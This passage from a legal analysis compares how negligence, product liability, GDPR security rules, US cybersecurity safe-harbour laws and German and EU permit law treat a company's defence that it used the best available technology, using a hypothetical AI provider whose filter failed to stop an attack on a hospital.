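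Only one company equipped its tugs with radios, and the rest left radios to their crews. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The judgment therefore rules out the defence that competitors do the same, but it does not make a company liable for lacking a device that nobody could obtain.

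Hand later expressed the duty of care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. When several precautions are possible, it is useful to compare the burden of each with the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose the hypothetical provider has the industry's best filter. With it, a serious attack has a 4% chance of happening in any year and would cause $200 million of harm, so the expected harm is $8 million a year. The provider could also verify the identity of users who ask the model to probe computer networks, or take more expensive steps.

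| Further precaution | Cost per year | Chance of an attack | Expected harm avoided per year | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | $1.5 million | Falls from 4% to 1% | $6 million | Yes |
| A stronger filter, added to the checks | $10 million | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $1 million | No |
| Switching off the model's hacking abilities, added to the checks | $30 million | Falls from 1% to 0 | $2 million | No |

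The provider is negligent if it omits the identity checks, even though no competitor has a better filter. The patients would still have to show that the checks would probably have stopped this attacker. If an attack could spread through many hospitals and cause $10 billion of harm, switching off the hacking abilities would avoid $100 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $30 million. The provider would then be negligent for offering those abilities, even with the checks in place.

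Courts rarely have such precise figures, and the probability is usually the hardest to estimate. The formula is still a useful guide to the evidence a court needs, which is what each omitted precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

With the identity checks in place, $2 million of expected harm remains each year, and the victims bear it under negligence law. Strict liability makes the provider pay whenever a defective product causes the harm, so the provider has a continuing reason to look for cheaper precautions.

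Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show why this incentive may matter for AI. The company in their model meets the transparency standard that its customers require but goes no further, because more openness would make its failures easier to prove. Its spending on safety depends on how likely somebody is to obtain evidence against it. In their worked example, a company with captive customers and no independent audits reduces the chance of harm from 60% to 37%, although eliminating the harm would be worth the cost. Liability tied to outcomes increases the company's safety spending even when evidence about its conduct is poor. That conclusion holds only if somebody can trace the harm to the product, which may be difficult if an attacker leaves no sign of which model they used.

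### Whether a safer design was feasible

In American product liability claims, arguments about available technology usually concern alternative designs. In *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, Ausness points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had no seat belts, brakes or landing gear. Hardly anyone would call it defective for that reason, because a fair comparison has to use the technology of 1903.

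The Texas Supreme Court's *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980) shows how hard it can be to decide what was available. In May 1973 a fishing boat hit a tree stump and threw out its driver. The boat circled back with the motor running, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a "kill switch" to stop the motor when the driver fell out. Racing boats had used homemade versions for 30 years. An inventor had applied for a patent on a simple switch in January 1973 but kept the idea to himself until 1974. The seller, which had assembled and sold the boat in March 1973, said no such switch was on the market at that time.

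The court distinguished custom, which is what an industry does, from the state of the art, which it defined as the "technological environment". That environment includes scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practical difficulties of putting an idea to use. The seller could therefore present evidence that no kill switch was available, and the jury found that the boat was not defective. But the court stressed that the jury weighs such evidence together with the product's usefulness and risks, and does not treat it as a separate defence.

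The dissent in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* objected that the test should be whether the manufacturer could have provided a kill switch, not whether a retailer could buy one. Otherwise, manufacturers could set their own standard of liability by not making the switch. This objection is stronger in AI, where the largest developers build their own safeguards. A prototype filter published by a university resembles the kill switch, because the idea works but nobody sells it. A leading provider could build such a filter itself, so it would need a better excuse than the lack of a commercial product, such as the time or computing power required.

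Texas now requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative design existed, according to CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources*. This includes proving that the design was affordable to produce. In a case summarised in Lexplug's *Smith v Aqua Flo Inc*, an expert showed that an automatic shut-off device was technologically available in 1980 but gave no evidence that it was economically feasible, and the claim failed. The patients would therefore need to show what a better filter would have cost as well as how it would have worked.

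The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted a similar rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law that courts may follow or reject. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative counts even if no manufacturer had adopted it, as long as the claimant can show that it was practical. The Restatement also allows that a design could be so dangerous and of so little use that it is defective even without an alternative, but this is unlikely to apply to a widely useful AI model.

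California's rule is more favourable to claimants than Texas's. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a claimant can show that a design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A provider that argues that no better design was feasible would therefore need evidence for this in California, whereas in Texas the patients would have to prove that a better design was feasible.

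Under section 4 of the Restatement, breaking a safety regulation makes a product defective with respect to the risks that the regulation was meant to reduce. Complying with one is evidence that the product was not defective, but section 4(b) still allows a court to find a defect. According to the Restatement's commentary, compliance may occasionally settle the matter if the regulation is recent, addresses the exact design in dispute and results from a thorough and expert process. The state AI laws that require companies to follow a risk management framework would not meet these conditions, because they do not prescribe the design of a filter.

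### Dangers that nobody knew about

American courts have also disagreed about whether a manufacturer should pay for an unknowable danger. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court did not allow asbestos companies to argue that nobody had known of the danger when they sold their products without a warning. It reasoned that the companies could spread the cost among their customers and that liability would encourage safety research. It also wanted to avoid long, confusing trials about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

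Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. It held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about, but that the manufacturer must prove the information was not reasonably available. Most American courts also limit liability to knowable dangers. In *State of the Art Evidence*, Terry calls the state of the art a "touchstone for manufacturer resistance to strict products liability".

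The *Feldman* test is close to the European defence but somewhat easier for a company to satisfy, because "reasonably available" information may not include the most advanced accessible knowledge. Both New Jersey cases concerned warnings, which would hardly have helped the hospital, because the attacker would have ignored a warning that the filter could fail and the patients would never have seen it.

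### AI models as products in American courts

American law has not settled whether an AI model is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a mushroom guide, after two readers who had relied on it became seriously ill.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case that a mother brought against a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not claims about the ideas in its answers. The ruling is a weak precedent because it was preliminary and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. On the same reasoning, the hospital patients would do better to focus on how the model's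 filter and access controls worked than on what the model wrote.

In several recent cases, the claimants proposed, as the alternative, restricting an existing system, which would not have required a technical advance. The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025, after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text but carried on conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI already had the means to stop those conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing among other things that the teenager had misused the product.

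Also in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, and awarded about $243 million against the company. The claimants argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Showing that no company had better driving software would not have answered that argument.

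A company can reply that a sufficiently restricted product is a different product. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court observed that a motorcycle with two extra wheels and a cab would be safer but would no longer be a motorcycle. The invented provider could similarly argue that a model without hacking abilities would be a different product, useless to the security staff who need those abilities. The reply is much weaker against identity checks or a gradual release, because the model would keep all its abilities and most legitimate users would still get access to them.

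Izquierdo Grau reports proposals to call an AI system defective if another system on the market could have avoided the harm at reasonable cost. But if courts compared only overall safety records, every system except the safest could be defective, and the safest could never be, however much harm it caused. Comparing specific features avoids both results. The patients could then propose adding identity checks to the provider's own model, and the provider would have to justify leaving them out even if its filter was the best on the market.

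## Data security: an appropriate level of protection and the breach that happens anyway

Besides injuring patients, the attacker in the invented case copied their medical records. In Europe, claims over the copied records come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It requires the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here the hospital, to keep the data secure, along with any contractor that handles the data for it. Unless the hospital had hired the AI provider to process its records, the provider had no duty under the GDPR to protect them, so the quality of its misuse filter is irrelevant to these claims. But the hospital can now make the same argument as the provider, that its own security was the best available and the attacker got in anyway.

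Courts and regulators have dealt with that argument since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so they have decided far more cases on it than on the equivalent argument under the AI Act.

### How Article 32 uses the state of the art

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the core wording of the GDPR's security rule in its own *Article 32 Security of processing*. An organisation must take technical and organisational measures that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". When choosing these measures, it must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of its data processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people.

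The state of the art is therefore one factor among several. It can raise the level of security the law requires, because a measure that was rare ten years ago may now be cheap and common. Cost can lower that level, so a tennis club with a list of members' phone numbers does not need a bank's security. ENISA relates the state of the art to the most recent stage of technological development, but adds that an organisation cannot comply just by completing a fixed checklist, because the right measures depend on the context and the risks.

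The article does not specify what happens when the best affordable measures still leave a high risk. On one reading, the factors limit what anyone can demand, so an organisation that has done everything feasible has complied. On the other, the organisation must achieve a level of security that suits the risk, and if no measure can do so, it should not process the data in that way. Article 36 of the GDPR supports the second reading, because it requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before starting any processing that would leave a high risk the organisation cannot reduce, and the authority can forbid the processing.

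An organisation can also reduce the risk without better technology, by keeping less data on its network. Suppose a hospital has records on 500,000 people, of whom 400,000 are former patients. If it moves the former patients' records to storage with no network connection, an intruder on the network can copy the records of at most 100,000 people, whatever security software the hospital uses. Like the AI provider that could have restricted access to its model, the hospital cannot show that it did everything possible just by showing that it bought the best software.

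### What a breach proves, and who has to prove the rest

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers and published personal data. More than six million people were affected, and several hundred sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. The agency produced documents about its precautions and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

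Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the EU's highest court, the CJEU, which gave its judgment in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) describes it as the first judgment specifically on those requirements.

The first ruling favours organisations that have suffered an attack, because it holds that a successful intrusion does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The CJEU reasoned that the GDPR sets up a system to manage risk, not to eliminate it. It also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved the opposite.

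The second ruling favours the people whose data the attacker took. The organisation must prove that its security was appropriate, including when somebody sues it for compensation. An organisation that kept poor records may therefore lose even if its security was good. The court thought that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effectiveness, and it expected the burden of proof to encourage organisations to do everything they can to prevent breaches.

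The CJEU also told national courts to identify the risks first, including their likelihood and severity, and then decide whether the measures suited those risks. The organisation has some discretion over which measures to choose, but the court must examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what practical effect they had, not only what it intended. An expert's report may help, but a court need not always order one and must not treat a favourable one as conclusive.

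An organisation is liable for harm from a criminal attack if its own breach of the GDPR made the attack possible, unless it proves that the breach did not cause the harm. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the case, a person's fear that somebody will misuse their data can itself count as damage. If all six million people had proved such damage and recovered €510 each, the agency would have owed about €3 billion.

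It is less clear how far the state of the art protects an organisation with less money or technical capacity. SCL, a British society for technology law, reports that the Advocate General, who advises the court, had proposed balancing people's interests against the organisation's "economic interests and technological capacity". That could excuse a hospital with an old network and few specialists. The judgment did not repeat the phrase. It referred to the cost of measures and to the state of the art, which does not depend on what one organisation can do.

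Under the GDPR, an organisation may use approved codes of conduct and certificates as one element in showing that its security was appropriate, and a regulator must consider them when setting a fine. Their legal effect is similar to that of the AI Act's Code of Practice. The hospital could show the court a certificate, but the court would still have to examine the hospital's actual security.

### Fines for measures that companies had not used

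The regulators' decisions are more specific about technology than the judgment is. In October 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, fined British Airways £20 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020) describes each step of the attack and identifies what the airline could have done at that point.

The attacker used the stolen password of a cargo contractor's employee in Trinidad and Tobago. The airline's remote access system hosted 243 applications, 13 of which did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker got in through one of the 13, reached the wider network and found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file. In August 2018 the attacker altered the airline's website so that it copied customers' card details to a site called BAways.com. The airline learned of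 this from a third party on 5 September, by which time the attacker had potentially accessed the data of about 430,000 people.

The ICO described multi-factor authentication and its alternatives as "readily available and mature", and found that the airline could have adopted them without excessive cost. The Microsoft software the airline was using already included some of the other missing controls. The airline's own policy required multi-factor authentication for all remote access. The airline said a risk assessment had justified an exception, but it could not find the document. The ICO therefore could not accept that the airline had considered the risk, the state of the art or the cost.

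The attacker also found card details that the airline had no reason to keep. A testing feature, left on by mistake since 2015, had been recording them in plain text, which exposed about 108,000 cards. The airline could have prevented that part of the loss by switching the feature off, without any advance in security technology.

British Airways made several arguments that a provider of AI models might also try:

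- **The attack was sophisticated.** The ICO replied that such attacks on global businesses are commonplace, and that many of the steps were well-known methods that the airline could have anticipated.
- **The regulator was using hindsight.** The ICO agreed that it must not rely purely on hindsight, but much of the guidance it cited predated the attack.
- **Airlines should not have to meet other industries' standards.** The ICO rejected this, because appropriate security depends on matters such as the data a company holds and the risk to people, not on which industry the company belongs to.
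- **The attacker might have found another way in.** The ICO answered that it was not punishing the airline for the attack itself, which had only exposed how weak the airline's security was.

The last answer is sound for a fine but would be less complete in a claim for compensation, where the company can try to prove that the missing measure made no difference. Because the company has the burden of proof, it would need more than speculation that a determined attacker would have succeeded anyway.

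Two weeks later the ICO fined the hotel group Marriott £18.4 million. Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020) explains that attackers had entered the systems of Starwood, another hotel group, in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 but did not discover the intrusion until September 2018, by which time the attackers may have accessed 339 million guest records. The fine covered only the months after the GDPR took effect. The ICO found that Marriott had not adequately monitored privileged accounts and databases or controlled critical systems, and had left some data unencrypted.

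In Marriott's case, the ICO treated published standards, including those of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and America's NIST, as evidence of the state of the art. This makes the term easier to apply, since a regulator can cite a document instead of surveying an industry. Marriott had followed the payment card industry's standard, but Clifford Chance reports that this did not reduce its responsibility for data the standard did not cover.

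The breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company, shows why courts and regulators need to examine how a company applies its security measures. In March 2023 an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the device. The attacker meanwhile gained administrator permissions and later stole data on 6.6 million people.

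| Company | Proposed fine | Fine imposed | Available measures the company had not used, or had not used properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways (2020) | £183.39 million | £20 million | Multi-factor authentication on every remote application; secure storage of passwords; detection of changes to the website |
| Marriott (2020) | £99.2 million | £18.4 million | Monitoring of privileged accounts and databases; stronger controls on critical systems; wider encryption |
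| Capita (2025) | £45 million | £14 million | Prompt isolation of a device after an alert |

The large reductions had little to do with the quality of the companies' security. British Airways and Marriott both objected to a draft procedure that based fines on turnover, and the ICO stopped using it. After recalculating the fines at £30 million and £28 million, the ICO took 20% off each, mainly because the companies had responded quickly and cooperated. It then deducted another £4 million from each because of the pandemic. Marriott also received some credit for investing in better security before it learned of the attack. HSF Kramer reports that the ICO's starting point for Capita was £58 million. Capita settled and admitted liability, and Inside Privacy describes the reduction from the proposed £45 million as part of that settlement.

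The fines were not proportional to the number of people affected. British Airways paid about £47 per person, and Capita about £2. *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a breach that exposed records on 2.2 million people, after intruders had moved through the company's systems unnoticed for three days. Miljödata's fine was less than one krona per person. Fines this small give a company little reason to buy expensive security, although compensation claims may add to what it has to pay.

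Regulators were still punishing elementary mistakes in 2026. In May, Italy's regulator fined the telecommunications company Wind Tre €1.7 million for data security failures that affected more than 365,000 customers, according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures*. Holzhofer (2026), in *5 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Unternehmen*, reports that France's regulator fined another company €5 million in November for storing customers' passwords in plain text and keeping data for years.

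None of the three British cases involved a company that had the best security in existence. In each, the ICO could point to a cheap, familiar precaution that the company had not taken. A hospital that had taken all the familiar precautions and lost its records to a method nobody had seen before would have a much better case than British Airways. The Bulgarian judgment suggests that the hospital could win if it could prove it had taken those precautions.

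### Grading measures by recognition and practical proof

TeleTrusT's guide, which ENISA helped to publish in English, offers regulators and companies a method for deciding which measures count as state of the art. Specialists rate each measure on how widely experts recognise it and on how well it has proved itself in practice.

The two ratings place a measure in one of three categories, which correspond to the three levels in the Kalkar judgment:

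| Recognition and proof in practice | Category |
|---|---|
| Low | Existing scientific knowledge and research |
| Intermediate | State of the art |
| High | Generally accepted rules of technology |

A measure therefore starts as research, becomes state of the art as companies adopt it and finally becomes routine. The highest score identifies a measure so well established that hardly anyone disputes it, rather than the most advanced one. Multi-factor authentication was at or near that point by 2018, so the ICO could criticise British Airways without deciding exactly where the state of the art lay.

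The guide's method works less well for new safeguards. The hypothetical AI provider's filter is the best on the market, but no competitor uses it and it has been running for only a few months, so it would probably score low on both scales and be classified as research. A weaker filter that ten companies had used for three years might qualify as state of the art. The method is reasonable for telling ordinary companies which products they can rely on, but it is a poor way to find the strongest protection against a new danger.

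Practical proof is also harder to collect in security than in most engineering. Fifty years of traffic show that a bridge can bear the load, but a security measure may be undefeated because it is strong or because attackers have not tried very hard. Neither scale measures whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### American laws that protect a company after a breach

Several American states have laws that reward companies for following a recognised security framework. These laws were the model for some of the AI defences described earlier, and they differ mainly in how much of an injured person's claim they block.

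Ohio passed the first such law in 2018. It gives companies an affirmative defence to tort claims (claims for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) alleging that poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, a company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 family of international standards. The programme must suit the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and its resources. When a framework changes, the company keeps the defence if its programme conforms to the new version within a year.

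Utah followed in 2021 with a defence that is not limited to tort claims and can cover how the company responded to a breach and notified people. But Utah added an exception under which a company loses the defence if it knew of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result.

Iowa's law of 2023 resembles Ohio's but measures the size of a programme by its cost. A programme is large enough if it costs at least as much to run as the company's estimated "maximum probable loss", which is roughly the damage a breach could do multiplied by its probability. If the worst plausible breach would cause $20 million of damage and has a 3% chance of happening, the company has to spend at least $600,000. This ties the defence to risk, which most frameworks do not, but it rewards spending instead of results. Deleting old records might cost $5,000 and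 prevent more harm than a $600,000 software contract, but it would contribute almost nothing towards the threshold.

Laws in Connecticut (2021) and Texas (2025) protect companies only from punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation to punish a defendant. Connecticut's protection does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or acted wilfully or wantonly. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for roughly that kind of conduct, so Connecticut's law may change the outcome of few cases.

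The Texas law, SB 2610, covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and its requirements increase with size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as a password policy and staff training. Those with 20 to 99 have to adopt a basic set of recognised controls, and those with 100 or more have to follow a full framework. The defence in Colorado's repealed AI act made no such allowance for small firms.

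| Law | What the company gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | A defence to the whole claim | Tort claims only |
| Utah (2021) | A defence to the whole claim | Lost if the company ignored a known threat that led to the breach |
| Connecticut (2021) | No punitive damages | Not for gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct |
| Iowa (2023) | A defence to the whole claim | Tort claims only; the size of the programme depends on the expected loss |
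| Texas (2025) | No punitive damages | Fewer than 250 employees |
| Federal health-data law (2021) | Possibly a smaller fine, an earlier end to an audit or a milder settlement | Recognised practices in place for the previous 12 months |

Suppose patients would otherwise win $3 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages over their stolen records. If the hospital's defence succeeded in Ohio, Utah or Iowa, the patients would receive nothing. In Connecticut or Texas, a hospital that qualified would still pay the $3 million. The federal law would not affect the patients' claim, because it concerns only how the health department treats the hospital.

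The outcome of the British cases could depend on which law applied. British Airways had multi-factor authentication on about 95% of its remote applications. In Ohio, a similar company could argue that this was reasonable conformity with a framework, even though the attacker came in through the other 5%. The claimant's best reply would be that the statute requires the company to comply with its own written policy, and it had not done so. Capita's 58-hour delay would be a serious problem in Utah, because the alert gave the company notice of the threat. Ohio has no equivalent notice exception, so the claimant there would have to show that the delay meant the company was not complying with its programme.

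In the hospital case, the Ohio defence would probably cover only claims over the copied records. The statute concerns unauthorised access to personal data, so patients injured when the equipment failed could argue that their claims fall outside it. The AI provider would have trouble using the defence because the patients complain that its filter let an attacker misuse the model, not that the provider failed to secure personal data it held.

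### Whether the American laws have improved security

It is hard to tell whether these laws have prevented any breaches. Companies do not have to register their programmes, so nobody can simply count how many adopted one because of the law. Many large companies already followed a framework for other reasons, such as customer contracts or insurance terms.

Even a useful law could have an effect too small to see in the statistics. Suppose a state has 100,000 companies, and 2,000 of them suffer a breach each year. If a tenth of the companies adopt a framework because of the law, and the framework reduces their risk by 30%, the number of breaches falls to 1,940. Chance alone could easily change the total by 60 from one year to the next. Attackers also change their methods, and companies get better at noticing breaches, so the number recorded can rise even when security has improved.

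Court judgments are unlikely to fill the gap. Most lawsuits over data breaches settle or fail early, often because claimants cannot show a real injury. A court would normally reach the defence only later, because deciding whether a programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework requires documents and expert witnesses. The defence might still influence the size of settlements, but the parties usually keep their reasons for settling private.

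Critics object more directly that such laws reward paperwork. When Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed a similar Florida bill in June 2024, he argued that protecting companies for substantial compliance would encourage them to do the minimum. The history of the payment card standard gives this some support. The American retailer Target was certified under that standard in September 2013, and about two months later intruders began stealing the details of some 40 million cards. British Airways had run a programme to prepare for the GDPR, but the ICO noted that it had not found any of the weaknesses the attacker used.

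These examples show that a company can have a certificate or a programme and still have bad security. Frameworks may still be useful, since companies that followed one and avoided a breach rarely make the news. But the examples are a reason to let courts weigh a certificate alongside other evidence, as California's SB 813 does for AI audits.

States could collect better evidence at little cost. Every American state already requires companies to notify people of certain breaches, and many also require a report to the attorney general. If those reports had to include which framework the company followed and whether it had used basic measures such as multi-factor authentication, researchers could combine them with surveys of companies without breaches to compare breach rates among similar companies with and without a framework. The comparison would be imperfect because careful companies are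 more likely to adopt frameworks, but legislatures could use it to decide whether the legal protection for companies justifies what people whose data was stolen lose as a result of it.

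## Industrial and nuclear permits: when the best available technique is not enough

Courts and regulators usually judge data security after a breach, but a factory or a nuclear reactor needs a permit before it can operate. The authority must therefore decide in advance whether the best available technology is good enough, and it can refuse the permit. For decades, permit law has dealt with the case that matters most for the state-of-the-art defence, where no better safeguard exists but the remaining risk may still be too high.

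### Germany's three levels

In German safety law, a permit can depend on any of the three levels of technology that the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished in the Kalkar case. To compare them, suppose that the invented provider needs a permit for its AI model and that the university prototype described earlier already exists.

| Level | What the company must use | German example | The provider's position |
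|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | Machine safety law | Passes with an ordinary filter |
| State of technology, usually translated as "state of the art" | The most advanced methods that work in practice, even if few companies use them | Air pollution law | Passes with the best filter, unless the prototype already works at scale |
| State of science and technology | Every precaution that the latest science considers necessary | Nuclear law | Fails if a necessary precaution is missing, whether or not anyone can build it |

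*Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik* (Heselhaus, 2024), written for the Swiss environment office, compares such clauses in the EU, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The clauses fall into the same three types in all four legal systems. The first two types take economic interests into account, sometimes implicitly. Heselhaus describes the third as aimed at the newest technology, even if no one has yet tried it in operation. The German courts have gone further than this description, which would make the third type only a stricter version of the second.

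### What Kalkar requires when nobody can build the precaution

Following a 1972 judgment on another reactor, the Constitutional Court held that a nuclear operator must take whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, *Technische Risiken und Recht*, 1981). If engineers cannot yet build one of those precautions, the authority must refuse the licence, because the law's requirements are not limited to what is technically feasible today.

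Suppose research shows that a reactor needs a containment shell able to withstand a pressure of 10 bar, but the strongest shell anyone can build withstands 8. Under the middle level, an operator with an 8-bar shell complies. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authority must refuse a licence because the shell falls short of 10 bar, even if the operator proves that nobody can build a stronger one.

The legal scholar Rudolf Lukes objected that the courts had reduced "science and technology" to science alone, and then equated science with everything humans know. Benda conceded that on this basis one could demand any amount of safety, including safety that nobody could afford or build. The court had anticipated this problem and set a limit it called practical reason. An authority may license a reactor if, by the state of science and technology, harm is "practically excluded". The uncertainty beyond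 that point comes from the limits of human knowledge, and everyone in a society that uses technology has to bear it.

This residual risk is much narrower than the risk left over after a company has done its best. It covers chains of events so unlikely that they are close to hypothetical, but not a known weakness that nobody can repair. As in product liability, the provider in the example could at best claim residual risk for the hospital attacker's exact method, not for attacks it had forecast.

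The court gave no figure for where practical reason ends. For routine releases of radioactivity, German regulations set "30-millirem" limits on yearly doses, and in 1980 the Federal Administrative Court treated dose limits as the outer boundary of the precautions an operator owes. No comparable number existed for accidents, and Benda thought that drawing the line there involves a value judgement that no one can make from statistics alone.

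It was also unsettled how much cost should count. The scholars Rüdiger Breuer and Peter Marburger proposed that operators should have to prevent real dangers whatever the cost, but reduce smaller risks only as far as was technically feasible and economically reasonable. Benda considered the proposal compatible with the constitution, provided that cost did not determine whether a precaution was necessary. It would be sensible to limit the state-of-the-art defence in the same way, so that it protects a company against demands to reduce an already small risk but does not apply to serious dangers.

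A standard this open gives much power to whoever applies it. The Federal Administrative Court held in 1985 that weighing scientific disagreements about nuclear risk is mainly the job of the licensing authority, not the courts. The Kalkar reactor was ready in the mid-1980s, but the state government had turned against it and withheld the remaining permits. The project ended in 1991, and the reactor never ran. Its supporters could fairly say that the outcome was decided on political rather than scientific grounds.

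### The EU's best available techniques

Few industries could operate under the nuclear standard. The EU holds ordinary factories to the "best available techniques", which Heselhaus places at Germany's middle level, with a binding minimum added. These techniques apply to large industrial plants and livestock farms, which numbered about 52,000 when the European Commission proposed its latest revision of the rules in 2022.

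*Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), known as the Industrial Emissions Directive, defines each word of "best available techniques". "Techniques" include a plant's equipment and the way a company designs, builds, maintains and operates the plant. A technique is "available" if it exists on a scale that the industry could adopt under economically and technically viable conditions and the operator has reasonable access to it, even if nobody in the EU uses it. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. The definition covers the whole environment because a device that cleans the air may pollute a river.

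These definitions would weaken the invented provider's argument. Checking users' identities and releasing a model in stages are ways of operating it, so they would count as techniques, and the provider could not limit the comparison to filters. But the university prototype would probably be what the directive calls an "emerging technique", one that could do better if somebody developed it commercially, and companies do not yet have to use those.

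### How experts in Seville turn practice into limits

The definition alone would leave every permit open to dispute. The EU avoids most of these disputes by deciding once for each industry what the best techniques can achieve. A bureau of the Commission's research centre runs this process in Seville.

The bureau convenes a working group of national officials, companies, environmental organisations and Commission staff. Plants fill in questionnaires about their equipment and emissions, and the bureau uses the answers to draft a reference document on the industry. The group tries to agree on which techniques are best and what emissions they produce. If some members disagree and have evidence for their view, the document records that view. A committee of member states then votes on the document's conclusions, and the Commission adopts them as a legally binding decision.

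The most important conclusions are the emission ranges that plants achieve in normal operation with the best techniques. Suppose the range for dust in some industry is 10 to 20 milligrams per cubic metre of waste gas. An authority must then set a limit in each permit that keeps the plant's emissions within this range, which means no more than 20. It may not prescribe a particular technology. An operator that reaches 20 with an old filter and cleaner fuel complies, while one that emits 25 with the most expensive filter on the market does not.

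An operator therefore gains little by arguing that nothing better exists. The working group has already studied plants that do better, and the operator would have to show why its own plant is different. Operators of existing plants also have plenty of time to prepare, since they have four years from the publication of the conclusions to comply, during which the authority updates their permits. New plants must comply from the start.

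The exception for disproportionate cost is fairly narrow. An authority may allow emissions above the range only if meeting it would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth, and only because of the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics. Suppose a new filter costs most plants €8 million and brings each neighbourhood benefits worth €10 million, but would cost one plant €30 million because it sits between a railway and a river. That plant may qualify for a looser limit, and the authority must give its reasons. A company does not qualify if it struggles to raise the €8 million because it is badly run.

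### When every plant uses the best technique and the air is still bad

Under Article 18 of the directive, the authority must add further measures to a permit if an environmental quality standard, such as a legal limit on a pollutant in the air people breathe, requires stricter conditions than the best available techniques can achieve.

Suppose the limit for a pollutant in a valley is 20 micrograms per cubic metre. Traffic and heating account for 11, and each factory that uses the best available techniques adds 3. Three factories bring the total to exactly 20. A fourth would bring it to 23, even though every factory in the valley would be among the cleanest of its kind. The authority could keep pollution within the limit without requiring better filters, either by refusing the fourth permit or by making all four factories cut production by a quarter, which would reduce their combined contribution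 from 12 to 9.

The quality standard accounts for the total harm from all companies, which a comparison between companies cannot do. The EU's Code of Practice for AI has no equivalent, because each signatory decides whether the risk from its own model is acceptable and nobody has to add the risks together. The risks that ten providers each accept could add up to a total that would alarm the public.

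The Court of Justice has enforced this side of the directive. In 2023 it ruled on Maritsa East 2, a Bulgarian coal-fired power station whose operator had sought an exception for its sulphur dioxide emissions. The court held that an authority must refuse such an exception if it would contribute to a breach of air quality limits. In 2024 the court considered the Ilva steelworks in Taranto, Italy, where the government had repeatedly extended the deadline for measures to protect public health. It held that if a plant causes serious and significant danger to health or the environment, the deadline may not be extended again and the plant must stop operating.

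However, Article 18 applies only where EU law has set a quality standard. If a factory emits a substance for which no standard exists, the authority needs another reason to require more than the best available technique. Even where there is a standard, it may be hard to show which of many sources is responsible for a breach. A rule like Article 18 also depends on someone having already decided how much pollution is acceptable, and nobody has made the equivalent decision for the most serious risks from AI.

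### Delay, industry influence and results

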